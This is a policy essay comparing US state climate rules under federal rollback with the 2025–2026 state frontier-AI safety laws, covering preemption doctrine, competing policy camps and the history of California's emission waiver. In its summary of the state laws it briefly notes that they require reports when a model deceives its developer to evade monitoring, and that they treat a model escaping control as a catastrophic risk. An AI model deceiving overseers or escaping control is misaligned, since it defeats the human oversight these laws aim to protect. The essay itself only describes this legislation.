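# State climate policy under federal rollback as a precedent for AI safety rules

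## State climate rules, state AI safety rules and the federal moves against them

In the United States, the federal government and the states both make laws on pollution, product safety and public health, and they often disagree. The federal government has backed away from limiting greenhouse gases three times since 2001, and each time states led by California have kept or extended their own rules. A similar dispute has now begun over artificial intelligence. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety of frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose AI systems), while the White House has been trying to remove state AI laws.

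Whether states can keep a policy alive while the national government opposes it, and whether the answer from climate carries over to AI, depends largely on what "alive" means. A law can stay on the books while the companies it covers mostly ignore it. States can also lose the power to legislate, but their rules can still survive if Congress copies them into federal law. In June 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, proposed something similar for AI, a "reverse federalism". As the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes it, Congress would write the three states' laws into federal law and then take away the states' power to legislate on the subject.

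### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a state law that clashes with it. Lawyers call this preemption and distinguish express, field and conflict preemption.

Congress can expressly preempt state law by writing into a statute that states may not legislate on some subject. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would do this. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, one clause would place a three-year restriction on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

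Courts infer field preemption, even without an express preemption clause, when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves the states no room to regulate. Federal law occupies the field of radiation safety at nuclear power plants, for example, so a state cannot write its own safety code for reactors.

Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a state-law claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because the federal rule of the time deliberately let carmakers choose among restraint systems.

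These differences matter most where the federal government has few rules of its own, as with frontier AI. Field and conflict preemption both depend on existing federal law that overlaps or conflicts with the state law. Express preemption requires only that Congress pass a law, which can forbid state rules without replacing them. A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress considered and dropped in 2025, would have done this.

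When Congress sets a standard, it can make it a floor, which lets states set stricter ones, or a ceiling, which doesn't. The Clean Air Act uses both. It sets a floor for factories and power plants, so a state may require lower emissions than the federal government does. For new cars, it generally bars states from setting their own standards, but California may seek federal permission, known as a waiver, to set stricter standards that other states may then copy.

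Congress faces the same choice in its AI bills. Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced models, in July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulation. Only a ceiling delivers that uniformity, because under a floor any state could still add to the national rules, and a developer would still have to check the laws of all fifty states.

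Courts can also strike down a state law when Congress has not acted. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts infer from it a limit on state laws, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Under this doctrine, a state may not discriminate against commerce from other states or burden interstate commerce out of proportion to the local benefit. For instance, in *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the Supreme Court struck down Michigan and New York rules that favored in-state wineries over out-of-state ones in direct sales to customers.

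AI laws face this problem too, because a developer in one state typically serves users in all of them. New York's legislators limited the RAISE Act to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says this narrower scope may help the act withstand legal challenges. In practice the limit excludes little, because a frontier model on general sale will almost certainly have users in New York.

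### Three federal retreats on climate

The first retreat began in March 2001, when President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty limiting rich countries' emissions, and dropped a campaign promise to regulate carbon dioxide from power plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then declined to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, but the agency had no limits in place when Bush left office. California meanwhile passed the first state law on greenhouse gases from cars, in 2002, and a statewide emissions target in 2006.

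In June 2017, during his first term, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 global climate accord. Several governors responded by forming the US Climate Alliance, a coalition of states committed to the Paris goals. The administration later replaced federal limits on power plant emissions with weaker ones and relaxed the standards for cars.

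The third federal rollback began in January 2025, when Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. In June 2025, Congress canceled California's permission to enforce its newest vehicle rules. In February 2026, the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions of those gases.

The first two retreats ended after eight and four years, when a president of the other party took office. State officials in those periods were in effect keeping climate policy going until federal policy returned, although they could not have known how long that would take. The third retreat is still under way and goes further, affecting the legal basis for federal regulation as well as particular rules.

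### The federal turn on AI safety

The federal government had less policy to undo on AI than on climate, as no federal statute governed the safety of frontier models. The main federal measure was President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the federal moves against state AI laws. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called for removing burdensome regulation and recommended limiting federal AI funding to states whose rules might make the money less effective. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national AI law with light requirements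 that would override existing and future state laws.

The administration then grew more worried about the technology. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. White House officials briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before release. The June order instead created a voluntary scheme in which participating companies give the government early access. Yet on June 12, CSIS also reports, the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

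By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a much stronger draft bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, as Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

That combination has no close match in the climate record. The administrations that fought California over car emissions were also resisting or weakening federal limits, so preemption meant less regulation. With AI, some people who want to displace state law also want the federal government to have powers that none of the three states has given itself. Preemption could therefore replace a state's AI law with a stricter federal one or with nothing, which would be very different outcomes for safety.

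### What the three state laws require

The state laws grew out of the veto of a tougher California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and then convened a working group, which published its report in June 2025. SB 53 was the legislature's attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53 described a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), a policy group.

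New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and the changes she negotiated became law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets out in full, repeals the original article and replaces it with one that closely follows California's wording.

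Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. The Daily Herald reported him saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation." Governor Gavin Newsom of California had made a similar case the year before. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his signing statement on the state's role beyond its borders "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework." Neither governor claimed that fifty separate laws would be best.

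The three statutes share most of their definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York's amended act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Biden's revoked order used the same figure. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties and the main civil penalties apply to large frontier developers, which, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

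| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
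| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

As of early December 2026, then, only California's law is in force.

All three laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the things the laws list: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. The laws do not cover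 job losses, discrimination or ordinary product defects.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The company must describe in it how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does to reduce the danger, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it guards against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The framework must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally. With each new release, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send a state agency a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

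Developers must report theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California requires the report within 15 days of discovering the incident. New York and Illinois require it within 72 hours of the developer knowing enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

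Illinois goes furthest beyond California and New York in its audit requirement. Legislators in both of those states considered outside checks but removed them before the final text, according to CSIS. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year, give it access to unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor examines the company's internal controls and checks whether it has complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, but the statute does not require the auditor to judge whether the model is safe.

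California's act protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Senate, contains nearly identical language. New York's act has no such section, though it leaves employees' rights under other laws intact.

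In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the Illinois amounts. New York and Illinois also have a registration system that requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of running the program. New York lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write further rules, including reporting requirements, so the state could expand what it requires without another vote of the legislature.

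The drafters clearly expected federal law eventually. SB 53 includes a clause making it inapplicable where federal law preempts it, which would be true without the clause. California's Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict, and a developer can then meet its California reporting duty by following the federal rule. New York has a similar provision. Illinois is stricter, accepting a federal rule only if it also requires comparable independent audits. California and Illinois themselves preempt local rules by barring cities and counties from regulating the same subject.

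### Emission limits and published plans

A tailpipe standard limits what a product may emit, regardless of how much pollution its manufacturer considers acceptable. Regulators set a figure in grams per mile, engineers test the car against it, and a manufacturer that misses it has to change the car or the mix of cars it sells.

None of the three AI laws contains a figure of that kind. Under these laws, a developer could find a serious risk in a model and still release it, as long as its own framework allowed the release and it described the assessment honestly. The rule closest to a ban, in New York and Illinois, bars a large developer from deploying a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. That statement lists little more than the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

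The laws make a company's promises enforceable. A large developer risks a civil penalty if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the biggest developers, so the fine is probably a weaker deterrent than the lawsuit and the publicity. A company can also change its framework without the state's approval, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

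It is reasonable for these laws to begin by requiring disclosure. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, supports this approach, arguing that detailed rules about conduct would fall behind such a fast-moving technology. Regulators knew how to measure exhaust before they limited it, but nobody has an equally settled test for whether a model could help build a weapon. There was also a political reason. CSIS found that the more restrictive state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies were already doing became law.

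The drawback of disclosure rules is that they reduce harm less directly than emissions standards do. A stricter tailpipe standard cuts pollution as cleaner cars replace dirtier ones. Disclosure can supply information that later AI policy will need, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as the hope behind SB 53. But it lowers the risk only if the company behaves more carefully under scrutiny or somebody with power over it acts on what it has published.

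## Three views of what the climate record means for AI

The debate over state AI laws has three broad camps, and each can find support in the climate record. Some people want states to keep legislating through a hostile administration, with any federal law setting only a minimum standard. Others think one or two large states should not govern a national industry, and they see California's car rules as a warning. A third group wants state laws to lead to federal law, which would then replace them category by category.

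Several of these people write only about AI, and others only about cars or air pollution, so a reader often has to infer the comparison between climate policy and AI from their premises. This takes some care, because an argument about smog or hiring software may not hold for an AI model that could help someone make a weapon.

### Federal law as a floor

In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) presents the Clean Air Act as a model for AI policy. Under the act, federal standards set a baseline and states may go further, as California did with car and truck rules that more than a dozen other states copied. She wants the same arrangement for AI because letting states try different approaches at the same time makes it more likely that someone finds out what works and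 what Congress should apply nationally.

Alvarez objects to a moratorium because it would remove state protections without replacing them. A ten-year freeze is also very long in this field, since ten years before she wrote, nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. She criticizes companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws, because many of them opposed the federal privacy bills that would have replaced a patchwork of state privacy laws.

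Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, draws on a different part of the Clean Air Act, Section 110, under which each state writes its own plan for meeting the EPA's national limits on air pollutants. Hung, a law professor at City University of Hong Kong, proposes that Congress similarly set minimum standards for AI, on matters such as accountability and discrimination, and leave states free to act as long as they meet them. He calls this conditional preemption and argues that in environmental law it has also guarded against federal inertia.

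Hung also proposes waivers, but he cites Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people on low incomes, rather than California's waiver for car emissions. A state can ask to depart from Medicaid's rules, try something new and have federal officials review the results. The choice matters because any state can apply for a Medicaid waiver, while only California can apply for the one on cars.

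Two other defenders of state authority barely mention climate when they write about AI. The California Attorney General (2025), Rob Bonta, asked congressional leaders in a letter to make any federal AI law "a floor, not a ceiling." He cited California's 32 of the top 50 AI companies as evidence that regulation and a thriving industry can coexist. (The state's older privacy law, which he also mentions, is better evidence than SB 53, which had not yet taken effect.) Bonta's office also defends the state's car rules, pointing out that the EPA has granted California more than 75 waivers under presidents of both parties, but he does not use this history in the AI letter.

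The premise about hostile administrations comes from Butler (2025), *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Butler heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, and wrote days after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. He argues that a president cannot cancel a state statute, so the order mainly directs officials to list laws they dislike, threaten broadband grants and look for lawsuits to bring. Because the administration keeps asking Congress for preemption, Butler infers that it knows current law doesn't stop the states. He mentions climate once, noting that the Justice Department joined a case against California's emission standards and might do the same with AI.

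Together these premises make a good case for persistence. States kept their climate rules through two hostile administrations, and they have a better legal position on AI because they don't need a waiver. The law review article *Federalism & Algorithms* (Rubenstein, 2025) states the principle that federal law can preempt state law, but the absence of federal law cannot.

The car rules are a poor example of a floor because they rest on an exception to a federal ban, and Congress has already canceled permission for the newest of them. Alvarez partly acknowledges this when she writes that a federal waiver backed California's policies "until recently." Her side can reply that state AI laws don't depend on a waiver. That protects them from a president acting alone, but Congress can still preempt them whenever it has the votes.

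Hung doubts that Congress could ban state AI laws while offering nothing in return. He thinks such a ban would raise problems under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. He also concedes that the failed moratorium would not have ordered states to do anything, and that the Supreme Court has never directly considered such a case. States could use his argument in court, but they could not rely on it when making plans.

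People who hold this view also disagree about how likely Congress is to override the states. Hung treats the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium in July 2025 as a clear rejection. Alvarez thinks the measure failed because of bad drafting and procedural trouble, and warns against reading the tally as a count of senators who oppose any ban. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported that in November attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to keep a moratorium out of the annual defense bill. They were worried about scams, chatbots that feed delusions and products that engage children inappropriately. A federal bill that kept state laws on those subjects and overrode only the laws on frontier AI might well divide them.

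The Justice Department can challenge state laws itself, although Butler says it has no standing to do so and can only join other people's cases. It sued Arizona directly over a 2010 immigration law, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down most of the provisions in dispute. The government won because Congress had legislated heavily on immigration. Congress has barely legislated on frontier AI, which is a sounder reason than Butler's to expect the state AI laws to survive.

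Two of the standard arguments for state power also fit frontier AI less well than they fit other AI law. The first is that the harms of AI are often local. Hung stresses this, citing facial recognition, hiring and predictive policing, but a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 covers would probably not stay in one state. The second is that states can experiment with different rules, but the three frontier laws are so alike that, apart from the Illinois audits, they offer little to learn from.

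Finally, Alvarez argues that if state laws ever do conflict, the conflict will push Congress to act, which is how the system should work. She cites the 1990s, when courts disagreed about the liability of online platforms and Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. But Section 230 shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. The example should worry people who want strong rules, because pressure from the states can produce a federal law weaker than the rules that prompted it.

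### Large states and a national market

The argument against letting a large state lead was made about cars before it was made about AI. During Biden's presidency, the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published a full version that does not mention AI. The site argued that carmakers spread their costs over the whole country and cannot afford to engineer a different fleet for each region. If California's market is too big to give up, officials in Sacramento therefore decide which cars families in Texas and Ohio can buy. The states that have copied California's standards, known as Section 177 states after a part of the Clean Air Act, extend its reach further.

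The commentary's author accepts state experiments whose effects stay within the state but objects to one state overriding the choices of the others, which the author calls "federalism turned on its head." Congress created the waiver because of smog, which was unusually bad around Los Angeles. Carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a car emits it, so the legal argument is that nothing about California justifies special treatment. Ohio, Texas and other states made a related claim in court, that the Constitution makes the states equal sovereigns and that federal law may not favor one of them without a strong local reason.

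A document from the Florida Attorney General's website extends the claim to California's climate disclosure laws. It criticizes the laws for making a company report emissions with no connection to California merely because it does business there. The disclosure laws are a closer parallel to SB 53 than any tailpipe standard, since they and SB 53 both make a company publish information about what it does outside the state.

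The AI version took shape at a September 2025 House hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (Frazier, 2025) begins with the founders, who replaced the Articles of Confederation partly because states were interfering with one another's trade. New York, for example, charged fees to ships that crossed its waters. Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, concludes that matters affecting the whole country's security and economy belong to the federal government even when it has not acted. He includes frontier AI among these matters, citing the risk that AI will help people make biological weapons.

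Frazier's most concrete argument concerns how companies build models. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the farms it affected were in other states. He thinks AI is different. Farmers could comply without changing the product, because "a pig is a pig," but models trained to satisfy different states would differ from one another, and no developer can afford fifty training runs. One state's training requirements would therefore affect every user in the country.

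Frazier also argues from consent that Americans should not live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. He mentions climate in a single sentence, where he treats car emission rules as a milder case of the same problem. He says those rules have produced the same dynamic, but that AI is distinct because losing access to the best models would be far worse than an inconvenience.

Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, draws on the history of the internet and makes no climate comparison. Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the internet flourished because Congress kept state regulators away from it in the 1990s. He also gives the best answer to the claim that states are laboratories. If a company cannot make a separate product for each state, it will build to the strictest state's rules and sell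 that product everywhere. A state that wanted to try lighter rules then cannot see their effects, and the country runs one experiment instead of fifty.

Thierer wants Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models and leave oversight to federal officials, who have technical staff and access to classified intelligence. He mentions the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal office that tests advanced models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection, and could regulate how their own police and schools use AI. Frazier proposes a similar division, in which the federal government regulates how AI is developed and states regulate how it is used.

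The claim about fifty training runs does not describe the laws the three states enacted. None of them prescribes how a developer must train a model, so a developer can use one model in all three states, and probably one safety framework. In fairness to Frazier, he testified before Newsom signed SB 53. New York's bill at that time would have barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk, as Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) noted the same month in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* Two states could easily have disagreed about what was unreasonable.

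New York's amendments removed that danger. In his testimony, Thierer quoted Governor Hochul, who negotiated the amendments, as saying the week before the hearing that it is hard when each state has its own rules. Frazier's argument would apply again if a state set its own safety test for releasing a model, because a developer would then have to meet the strictest test in the country or stay out of the state that set it.

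The claim that carmakers cannot handle more than one standard is also too strong. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from the history that the industry could handle two, California's and the federal one, but not more. The Clean Air Act limits the number to two by making other states choose between them. Nothing in AI law sets such a limit, although so far the states have copied one another voluntarily.

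The equal sovereignty argument is weaker for AI than for cars. Opponents of the waiver could point to a federal statute that gave California a power it denied to the other 49 states. California has no special power over AI, since New York and Illinois have used the same power and Texas could too. Frazier therefore needs a broader principle, that a state's economic size should not let it shape life in other states. The pork decision suggests that courts will do little to enforce that principle, so it works better as advice to Congress than as a ground for striking down SB 53.

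The consent argument also applies in the other direction. If a lightly regulated model helps someone cause a disaster in Los Angeles, Californians will have borne a risk they had no vote on. Frazier would answer that this is why Congress should decide. But if AI may help people build biological weapons, as in his own example, it matters a great deal who oversees developers until Congress acts. Thierer says that Congress should preempt state frontier rules and could consider light transparency or liability rules of its own. If Congress only preempted the state rules, frontier developers would have no binding safety rules of this kind.

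### State law as a bridge to federal law

In a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Fu and Phillips-Robins examined how Congress had treated earlier technologies. They found that Congress preempted state laws for three main reasons: to stop conflicting laws from breaking up a national industry, to keep an outlier state from imposing its rules on everyone, or to use expertise that only the federal government had. Congress usually replaced the state rules with a federal one, and it rarely took over a whole field.

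Car emissions are one of their own examples. California set the first limits in the early 1960s. After failing to stop them, the industry argued that California was a special case that other states didn't need to follow. Then New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering rules of their own, and carmakers started asking for a national standard. Congress authorized federal limits in 1965 and overrode state limits in 1967, with the exception for California. On this view, the state rules did their job by forcing a federal one, and the best time for such a bargain may be after state laws have begun to conflict but before they are deeply entrenched.

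They set a stricter test for a single outlier state. Its rule must differ from other states' rules, be flawed in substance, and have a real chance of becoming the national standard. Vermont's 2014 law on labeling genetically modified food met all three conditions. Most experts thought such food posed no additional risk, and about half the states had similar measures pending. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a federal statute that replaced it with a much weaker requirement.

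Fu and Phillips-Robins applied these tests to AI in September 2025 and found little reason for broad preemption. The most likely outlier was Colorado, which had passed a sweeping law on discrimination by AI systems that no other state had followed. (Colorado has since replaced that law with a lighter one.) They thought the case for federal rules was strongest for the development of the most advanced models, where the market is national and the federal government has expertise that states lack. Three states have since passed laws on frontier AI, but the laws hardly conflict and none of the three is an outlier. Of the three historical reasons for preemption, only expertise clearly applies to frontier AI today.

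*AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) argues that preemption should be as broad as the federal policy that comes with it, and no broader. Under this rule, a federal law on transparency and whistleblowers at AI companies could displace the matching sections of SB 53, but not state laws on self-driving cars. Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, takes his examples from airlines and electricity and does not discuss climate.

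The airline case is instructive because in 1978 Congress barred state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while cutting its own rules on the same subjects. States still decided who was liable for damaged luggage and where a city could put an airport. By then regulators had decades of experience with aviation and knew what they were giving up. Bullock thinks nobody can know that about AI yet, so he would preempt narrow categories for short periods, perhaps two years at a time, and let Congress learn from what states try in between.

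By July 2026 there was a specific federal bill to evaluate, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far and would accept the loss of the three state laws in exchange for it, because he thinks states lack the regulatory capacity a federal agency could have. Illinois requires audits, but the auditor works for the company it audits, and the statute gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules. He expects auditors to compete to be undemanding, and says a federal agency could license them and set minimum standards. He also notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework, and that the state has no realistic way to make it publish more.

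Bullock still opposes the bill as drafted because he thinks its preemption clause reaches far beyond those three laws. The clause covers state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." He expects courts to judge state laws by their practical effect, whatever their wording, and to strike down some laws on chatbots and child safety too. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a 2026 reply to him, argues that he overlooks the word "model." It defines a model as only the trained weights and treats a chatbot built on one as a product, which states could still regulate. It adds that a chatbot's operator can usually comply by adding filters or warnings, without retraining the model.

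The reply is persuasive about most of Bullock's examples, but it doesn't resolve his larger worry that the clause would also block stronger frontier laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029. The exchange also shows a practical weakness in preempting state laws category by category. Two careful readers who both want Congress to act cannot agree on what one short clause would preempt, so courts would probably spend much of a two- or three-year window settling the question.

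The fullest account of how states and the federal government shape each other's policy comes from climate policy. Carlson (2008), a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, observed in *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change* that the boldest state climate programs came from states that federal law had already singled out. She coined the term iterative federalism for this arrangement, in which federal law gives a state or group of states special power to regulate while holding it to national standards. One level of government makes a policy, the other responds, and the first then revises its own.

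California's car standards had gone through at least nine such rounds when she wrote. Usually California acted and the federal government followed within a year or two. In the Northeast, the federal government acted first. In 1990 Congress capped sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants and let the plants trade emission permits. Northeastern states, which the Clean Air Act had grouped to deal with smog, borrowed the idea for other pollutants. The EPA then extended their program to eleven more states. The northeastern states later used the design for the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a cap on carbon dioxide from power plants.

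Carlson argues that neither California's greenhouse gas standards for cars nor the northeastern cap would have happened without the federal role. California had built a capable air agency over decades, under a federal law that required results and gave the state special powers. No federal statute has done anything comparable for AI in California, New York or Illinois.

Carlson suggested trying the scheme in other fields, though she did not write about AI. Congress would let one state set stricter rules and bar the others from writing their own, which avoids fifty separate systems while still letting one state experiment. For AI, that might mean a federal standard and a California standard, with other states free to choose between them. This would address Thierer's complaint about a patchwork, but his colleagues would object on grounds of equal sovereignty. Carlson also differs slightly from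 the rest of this camp because the leading state in her scheme never gives up its role.

All of this depends on the federal government doing its part. Carlson's example had already stalled when she published it, because the EPA had refused California the waiver for its greenhouse gas standards in December 2007. In 2025, Bullock thought the talk about a deal on AI would most likely produce nothing. In 2026, he doubted that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, would make the new safety regime a priority, but he thought the legal powers were worth having for a later administration.

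The climate record also shows that preemption can outlast the policy that justified it, a risk that none of these writers on AI dwells on. Congress made the 1967 ban on state car standards permanent, but the federal regulation that states were to get in exchange depended on what later administrations chose to regulate. When the EPA gave up that role for greenhouse gases in 2026, the states did not get their power back. Bullock's short preemption windows are a good defense, because state authority would return automatically unless Congress renewed the ban.

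### Five factual questions

These camps disagree partly about values, such as how much weight to give national uniformity, but much of their disagreement is about facts that the climate record can help settle.

- Authority: how far can states go without federal permission? The car rules depended on a waiver and the AI laws do not, but both are open to an act of Congress.
- Influence over companies: do companies apply a large state's rules everywhere? Scholars call this spread the California effect. Bonta's allies hope for it and Thierer complains of it, so both sides need it to be real.
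- Coalitions: do states that act together stay together, and do they get results? If they copy one another closely, the fear of fifty conflicting laws loses much of its basis.
- Courts: can states defend their own laws, and can they stop a federal rollback? A victory that takes six years is worth less in AI than in climate.
- Speed and reach: does AI leave time for the slow exchange that Carlson and Bullock describe? About fifty years passed between the first electric light in American homes and the 1935 law that divided power over electricity between Washington and the states. A model's weights can also cross a state line in seconds, which no power plant can do.

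## California's power to set vehicle emission standards, 1967 to 2026

California limited car exhaust before the federal government did. In 1967, Congress banned states from setting emission standards for new cars but let California keep setting its own if it obtained a federal waiver. For the next forty years, the federal government granted these waivers almost routinely. Then California requested one to regulate greenhouse gases, and since then federal policy on the waiver has changed every time the White House has changed parties.

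### Smog and the 1967 law

In July 1943 a thick, stinging fog settled over Los Angeles, and residents at first took it for a Japanese chemical attack. Scientists took years to trace the smog to cars. According to *Commandeering, Preemption, and Vehicle Emissions Regulation Post-Murphy v. NCAA* (Raether, 2020), Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, published the first study making the link in 1950, and California passed the country's first vehicle emission standards in 1961.

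The legislature had ordered the work two years earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), a 1959 statute gave the state's public health director until February 1960 to decide how much pollution exhaust could contain without harming people's health or irritating their senses.

Carmakers at first fought California's emission rules, then asked for a national standard once other states were considering their own. The shift makes commercial sense because a company can build a special version of a car for one big state, but building different versions for several states would split up its production.

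In the Air Quality Act of 1967, Congress overrode state emission standards for new cars everywhere except California. The first proposals covered all fifty states. California's members of Congress negotiated the exception, arguing that the state had unusually bad air and had pioneered emission controls. Representative John Moss of California told the House that the state offered the country "a unique laboratory" for developing them.

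The statute offers a waiver to any state that had adopted emission standards for new vehicles, other than crankcase emission standards, before March 30, 1966. It does not name California, but only California had met that condition, so no other state can ever qualify.

### Sections 209 and 177

Section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act contains the ban on state standards, and Section 209(b) contains the waiver. California first has to determine that its standards, taken "in the aggregate," protect people's health and welfare no less than the federal ones do. The EPA then gives public notice, offers a hearing and must grant the waiver unless it finds one of three things:

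- California's determination was arbitrary and capricious, which is how lawyers describe a decision without a reasonable basis.
- California "does not need such State standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions."
- The standards or the way California enforces them are inconsistent with Section 202(a), under which regulators have to consider whether the technology is feasible, what it costs and how much time manufacturers need.

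None of the three grounds lets the EPA refuse a waiver because it thinks the standards are bad policy. An administrator who dislikes the standards has to base a refusal on one of those grounds, and can expect a lawsuit if it doesn't clearly apply.

Congress added the words "in the aggregate" in 1977. Before then, California's standards had to be stricter than the federal ones. The state wanted a tighter limit on nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog, but engines that met it had trouble meeting the federal limit on carbon monoxide. The change let California combine a tighter nitrogen oxides limit with a looser carbon monoxide limit, as long as its standards taken together protected people at least as well as the federal ones.

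In the same year Congress added Section 177, which lets other states adopt California's standards. A state that does so must have a federally approved plan for meeting air quality limits, copy without changes standards for which California has a waiver, and give manufacturers at least two years' notice. It does not need the EPA's approval to adopt the standards. The Congressional Research Service reports that by 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for about 40 percent of new car and light truck registrations and about a quarter of new heavy vehicle registrations.

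Section 177 lets other states copy California's standards, so a single waiver has a very wide effect. If California loses a waiver, the states that copied those standards also lose the right to enforce them.

Congress has adjusted these powers several times since. In 1990 it extended the scheme to off-road engines, but barred all states, including California, from setting standards for new locomotives and for small engines in new farm and construction equipment. A spending law for 2004 stopped states other than California from setting new standards for small gasoline engines, such as those in lawn mowers. These changes were narrow, but they show that Congress has always been able to amend California's special status.

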